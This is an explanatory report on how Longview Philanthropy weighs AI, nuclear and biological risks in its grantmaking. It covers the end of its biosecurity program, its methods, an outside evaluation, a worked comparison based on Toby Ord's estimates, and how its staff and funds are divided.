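In April 2026 Longview still listed biosecurity as one of its three grantmaking areas. By late November, Longview Philanthropy's *About* described only an AI program and a nuclear program. The page lists no biosecurity grantmaker, though one member of the content team covers the subject along with AI governance and nuclear policy. Longview does not appear to have announced leaving the field, and it still names biological threats among the risks it wants to reduce.

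Longview could continue to fund biosecurity in two ways. Its AI program can pay for work on AI-assisted biological attacks, as the public fund did in 2025. Major donors can also give directly to organisations that Longview recommends, though many of those recommendations are private. Longview does not appear to have published any new grant purely for biosecurity since 2023, so outsiders can't tell how much of this funding continues.

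Losing the fund's money will make little difference to biosecurity. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects to direct more than $100 million to the field in 2026, according to its *Request for Proposals*. That is over 300 times what the Emerging Challenges Fund gave to purely biosecurity projects in its first three years. The closure matters more to donors who want a second opinion on biosecurity, because Longview no longer lists a specialist grantmaker who could give one.

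## How does Longview weigh nuclear and biological risk against AI?

Longview has separate programs for AI and nuclear weapons but none for biosecurity, and its AI team is growing much faster than its nuclear team. Its published method explains part of this. The rest depends on judgements that Longview mostly keeps private and on what its donors want to fund.

### The stated method

Longview chooses which problems to work on before it chooses grants. It looks for problems that would make a huge difference if solved, that it can make progress on quickly (*tractability*), and that receive little money and work relative to their size (*neglectedness*). Its staff then look within each field for the areas where more funding would help most.

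Two of Longview Philanthropy's stated grantmaking principles matter a lot to how it weighs these risks. It counts everyone equally, including future generations, who it thinks could make up almost everyone who will ever live. This favours work on whichever risk is most likely to end humanity. Longview is also risk-neutral, so it values a 1% chance of saving a million lives as highly as saving 10,000 for certain. A risk-neutral funder has no reason to prefer nuclear work just because it has a longer track record than AI safety.

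For each promising grant, staff ask what would happen without Longview's money, how cost-effective the grant is and why it might fail. Longview recommends the grant to donors if at least two staff members consider it exceptional after the investigation. Donors then get a report that includes the strongest case against the grant and numerical predictions of its results. The two-person rule prevents one enthusiastic grantmaker from recommending a grant alone, but it doesn't require staff to compare causes. Two nuclear specialists could agree that a nuclear grant is exceptional without asking whether an ordinary AI grant would do more good.

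### What an outside evaluation found

Giving What We Can evaluated the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023 and also looked at Longview's other grantmaking. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) was favourable. It found that Longview had a wide network of expert advisers and took objections seriously, and that the recipient of one older grant had done at least as well as Longview forecast. However, forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when considering a renewal.

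This was a fairly light evaluation. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning and internal discussion. Longview gave it partial access to information on the fund's grants and to the reasoning behind six others, with some sensitive details removed. Townsend saw only one grant that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then not funded. Townsend also declared a conflict of interest, because Giving What We Can had started the fund and asked Longview to run it, and both organisations were then part of Effective Ventures.

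Longview had no set metric for how much good a grant does and no fixed bar a grant must clear, which is the most important finding for comparing causes. Staff made a rough, informal ranking of the options and funded those at the top. Townsend raised this as a possible weakness, but Longview argued that a metric would take a lot of work to maintain and that it made few enough grants to keep track of them without one. It said it would reconsider if the number of grants grew enough. The money Longview directs has grown a lot since then, but there is no public sign of whether it has adopted a metric.

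An informal ranking works reasonably well for similar grants, such as those to two AI policy groups in Washington. It is much less reliable for comparing AI research with talks between American and Chinese nuclear experts. For that, staff need a common unit, such as the reduction in existential risk per dollar, or must rely on an overall judgement that outsiders can't check. Townsend had the same difficulty and could not say whether an extra dollar would do more in Longview's fund or in the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more AI grants. Giving What We Can planned to split its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the two. That is a sensible response to the uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that the two funds were equally good.

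### The policy of spreading money across causes

Giving What We Can explained in December 2022 that the mixed fund supported several causes from its first round because even expert grantmakers were very unsure which risk the next dollar would reduce most cost-effectively. The proportions were meant to show how the fund might divide its money in future. If one cause proved notably and persistently more cost-effective, the fund would probably put choosing the best grants ahead of variety.

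Uncertainty alone is a weak reason for a risk-neutral funder to spread its money. If it thinks AI grants are slightly better on average, it should fund only those until the best ones have enough money. But a public fund also has to suit donors who disagree about which risk matters most, and its managers can learn from making small grants in several fields. The fund's 2025 grants were mostly for AI. Longview does not appear to have said whether this was because AI had met the 2022 condition.

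### The case for putting AI first

The argument starts with how likely and how bad an AI catastrophe could be. Longview Philanthropy's *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2022 survey in which researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. Their mean estimate of the chance that the effect would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 14%, though a very worried minority could have pulled that mean well above the typical answer. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and its 2059 estimate now looks late.

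AI safety was also neglected. Longview estimated in 2023 that the field received less than $100 million a year, about 0.1% of global investment in AI. AI may also increase biological and nuclear risk, by helping people make pathogens or making nuclear deterrence less stable, so some AI grants reduce several risks.

Tractability is the weakest part of the case for AI. Longview Philanthropy's *How to Solve the World's Biggest Problems* (2023), a factsheet for Cargill's TED talk, says that making AI safe probably means solving "massive open problems", which could take decades. For pandemics, it lists things governments could start buying now, such as better respirators and vaccine factories.

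### The case for nuclear and biosecurity work

Nuclear philanthropy is so small that one funder can make a large difference. Philanthropists worldwide give roughly $45 million a year to reduce nuclear risk, which is less than Longview directed across all its causes in 2025. A $1 million grant is about 2% of that $45 million, and few other funders would step in if Longview left. Biosecurity has a much larger backer in Coefficient Giving. This could explain why Longview kept a nuclear program but has no biosecurity program, although Longview hasn't given that as a reason.

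Both risks also threaten people alive now, so the case for reducing them doesn't depend on longtermism. Longview Philanthropy calls such work "win-win" because it protects present and future people.

If Robichaud is right that a nuclear war could make governments careless with AI, nuclear grants are also partly a way to reduce AI risk. Harris wrote in *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* that in the worst case a nuclear war could itself permanently destroy humanity's potential.

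### A worked example with Toby Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose endorsement Longview Philanthropy carries on its home page, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source over the next century in *The Precipice* (2020). Suppose a funder wants to lower total existential risk by 1 in 100,000. The last column shows how much of each risk it would have to remove:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Cut needed in that risk |
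|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

On Ord's estimates, a dollar spent on nuclear risk must cut that risk by a proportion 100 times larger to match a dollar spent on AI. For engineered pandemics, the proportion needs to be only about three times larger. Longview hasn't published a calculation like this, and Ord's endorsement doesn't mean that its staff use his estimates.

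Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If his AI figure is three times too high and his nuclear figure three times too low, AI risk is about 11 times nuclear risk, not 100 times. The gap between AI and engineered pandemics could disappear, so these estimates give little reason to neglect biosecurity.

The sum also ignores how much money each field already has. If every doubling of a field's funding cuts its risk by the same proportion, an extra dollar does half as much good in a field with twice the money. On that assumption, AI safety would need about $4.5 billion a year, 100 times the nuclear total, before an extra dollar did equal good in both fields. In Longview's 2023 figures, AI safety had only about twice the nuclear total, so the difference in funding closed very little of the gap. Counting government money would make nuclear work look even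 less neglected.

The indirect effects of a war could matter more. If there is a 20% chance of a great-power nuclear war this century, and such a war would raise the risk from AI by two percentage points, preventing it would avoid 0.4 points of AI risk on top of Ord's 0.1 points of direct nuclear risk. That reduces the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk from 100 to 20. Nobody knows the right numbers, but fairly modest assumptions make the indirect effects several times larger than the direct one.

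The sum also gives no weight to a war that kills a billion people if the survivors eventually recover. Someone who counts only deaths would compare 800 million expected deaths from AI (a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people) with 200 million from nuclear war (a 20% chance of killing one billion). AI is still the larger risk, but only by a factor of four, and an unusually good nuclear grant could easily make up for that. Longview can't rely much on this argument itself, because it counts future people equally, but many of its donors could.

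Ord's estimates support putting more money into AI than into nuclear work, but not dropping nuclear work altogether, because the best grants in a small field may be many times better than the next AI grant. Nobody can measure how much a grant reduces either risk, so how to divide the money depends heavily on grantmakers' judgment of particular projects.

### How Longview divides its staff and money

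Longview's AI team grew from two grantmakers when Longview announced a new service for AI donors in 2025 to six by the end of that year, and it now has ten staff. The nuclear team had four people at the end of 2025 and still has four. Longview also lists an AI donor adviser outside the grantmaking team who investigates AI grants.

Some of Longview's AI staff focus on *digital minds*, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, rather than on preventing a catastrophe. Longview has a separate Digital Sentience Fund for this. When Longview advertised its funds on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025, the Digital Sentience Fund's manager commented that averting an AI takeover was a consideration but not the main goal. One reader who endorsed the Frontier AI Fund was lukewarm about the Digital Sentience Fund, expecting it to pay for unfocused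 work.

The Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025. It granted $11.1 million of that to 18 organisations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Those grants total about three times the roughly $3.5 million that the mixed fund granted in its four years. By August 2026 Longview Philanthropy had removed these sums from the fund's page, and there is no readily available figure for the fund's size since then.

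The AI program has also begun inviting proposals on a larger scale. In 2026 it held an open call on extreme power concentration, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*. The nuclear Consortium, which has several funders, offers at most $1 million per project, half the upper figure.

Longview has not published how the money it directs is divided between causes, or a total for the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund to compare with the Frontier AI Fund's. AI very likely receives the largest share, given the size of its AI team and the Frontier AI Fund, but staff numbers are a poor guide to the exact split because one grantmaker can handle $500,000 or $10 million a year. In a job advertisement from the same period, Longview said it wanted to raise much more money for "top priorities in AI safety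 and nuclear weapons policy", but did not mention biosecurity.

### What Longview tells donors

Longview adapts its advice to what a donor already knows and cares about. In the 2025 announcement, Longview Philanthropy said that it meets major donors "where they are", often helping them learn about some or all of AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy. But it also said that its core focus was educating and advising new major AI donors, roughly at the level of the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth.

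The new service was for people who wanted to give more than $100,000 a year to AI and already understood the case for it. They could see Longview's top AI recommendations, pay into the Frontier AI Fund and have a call to find suitable grants. This makes sense whatever Longview thinks of the other risks, because teaching someone about a field from scratch takes a lot of staff time, which is easier to justify for a very large gift.

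Longview also argued that these donors could fill gaps left by the biggest AI funders. Some projects, for example, need money from a particular country, or from several donors so that they don't depend on one. Longview thought a donation that filled such a gap could be several times more valuable than more money from existing donors. The service covered only AI at first, but by late 2025 Longview was also offering donors at this level its nuclear fund.

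Longview's emphasis on AI probably reflects both its own priorities and donor demand. It chose to make new AI donors its core focus, which is hard to explain unless it thinks AI grants are especially valuable. But it can only direct money that people are willing to give, and it had already found interested groups among finance professionals and the employees of a technology company.

Longview's mission is to move "impact-adjusted money", which combines how much a donor gives with how much good each dollar does. Suppose a donor would give $10 million to nuclear work but only $1 million to AI. If Longview thinks a dollar does five times as much good in AI, it should encourage the nuclear gift. If it thinks a dollar does 100 times as much good, it should recommend AI. Longview's recommendations to donors with no preference would be the clearest evidence of its own ranking, but it does not publish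 them.

### What Cargill has said in public

Cargill's best-known public statement on these risks is her April 2023 TED talk, given while she was Longview's president. She asked what would happen if the richest 1% of people gave 10% of their income or 2.5% of their wealth, whichever was higher. Longview calculated in a factsheet that this would raise at least $3.5 trillion in the first year beyond existing donations. It proposed spending $300 billion on preventing pandemics, $2 billion on nuclear risk and $1 billion on AI safety, compared with $1.03 trillion on clean water and $840 billion on clean energy research.

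These amounts depend on what each plan costs, so they don't rank the risks. Most of the pandemic money, $230 billion, would buy protective respirators for essential workers around the world. The nuclear money is an endowment that would produce $150 million a year at an assumed return of 7.5%, enough to quadruple the field's funding from just under $50 million. The $1 billion for AI would increase safety funding tenfold, but only for one year. In that year, AI would get about six times as much extra money as nuclear work, even though its total is half as large.

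The factsheet is Longview's document, and what Cargill said may have differed from it. According to automated summaries by TwinMind and Video Highlight, both titled *How to Solve the World's Biggest Problems*, she called for pressure on AI companies to slow down and potentially stop. The factsheet doesn't include that demand. Both summaries also say she warned about nuclear false alarms and the 15 minutes an American president might have to respond to an apparent attack. According to Video Highlight, she presented her list as only one way to spend the money. Neither summary includes a ranking of the three risks.

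In the conversation, Cargill recommended donating to the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly and, for global health, to GiveWell, according to TwinMind. That advice was for a general audience, so it is little evidence of what she told major donors in private. Longview's older AI page referred major philanthropists who wanted to learn more to her, so introducing wealthy people to AI risk was part of her job.

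Cargill discussed the same themes on *The TED Interview* in May 2024. TED describes the episode as covering extreme poverty, the next pandemic and the cost of reducing "other risks to our planet". Cargill does not appear to have publicly ranked AI, pandemics and nuclear war.
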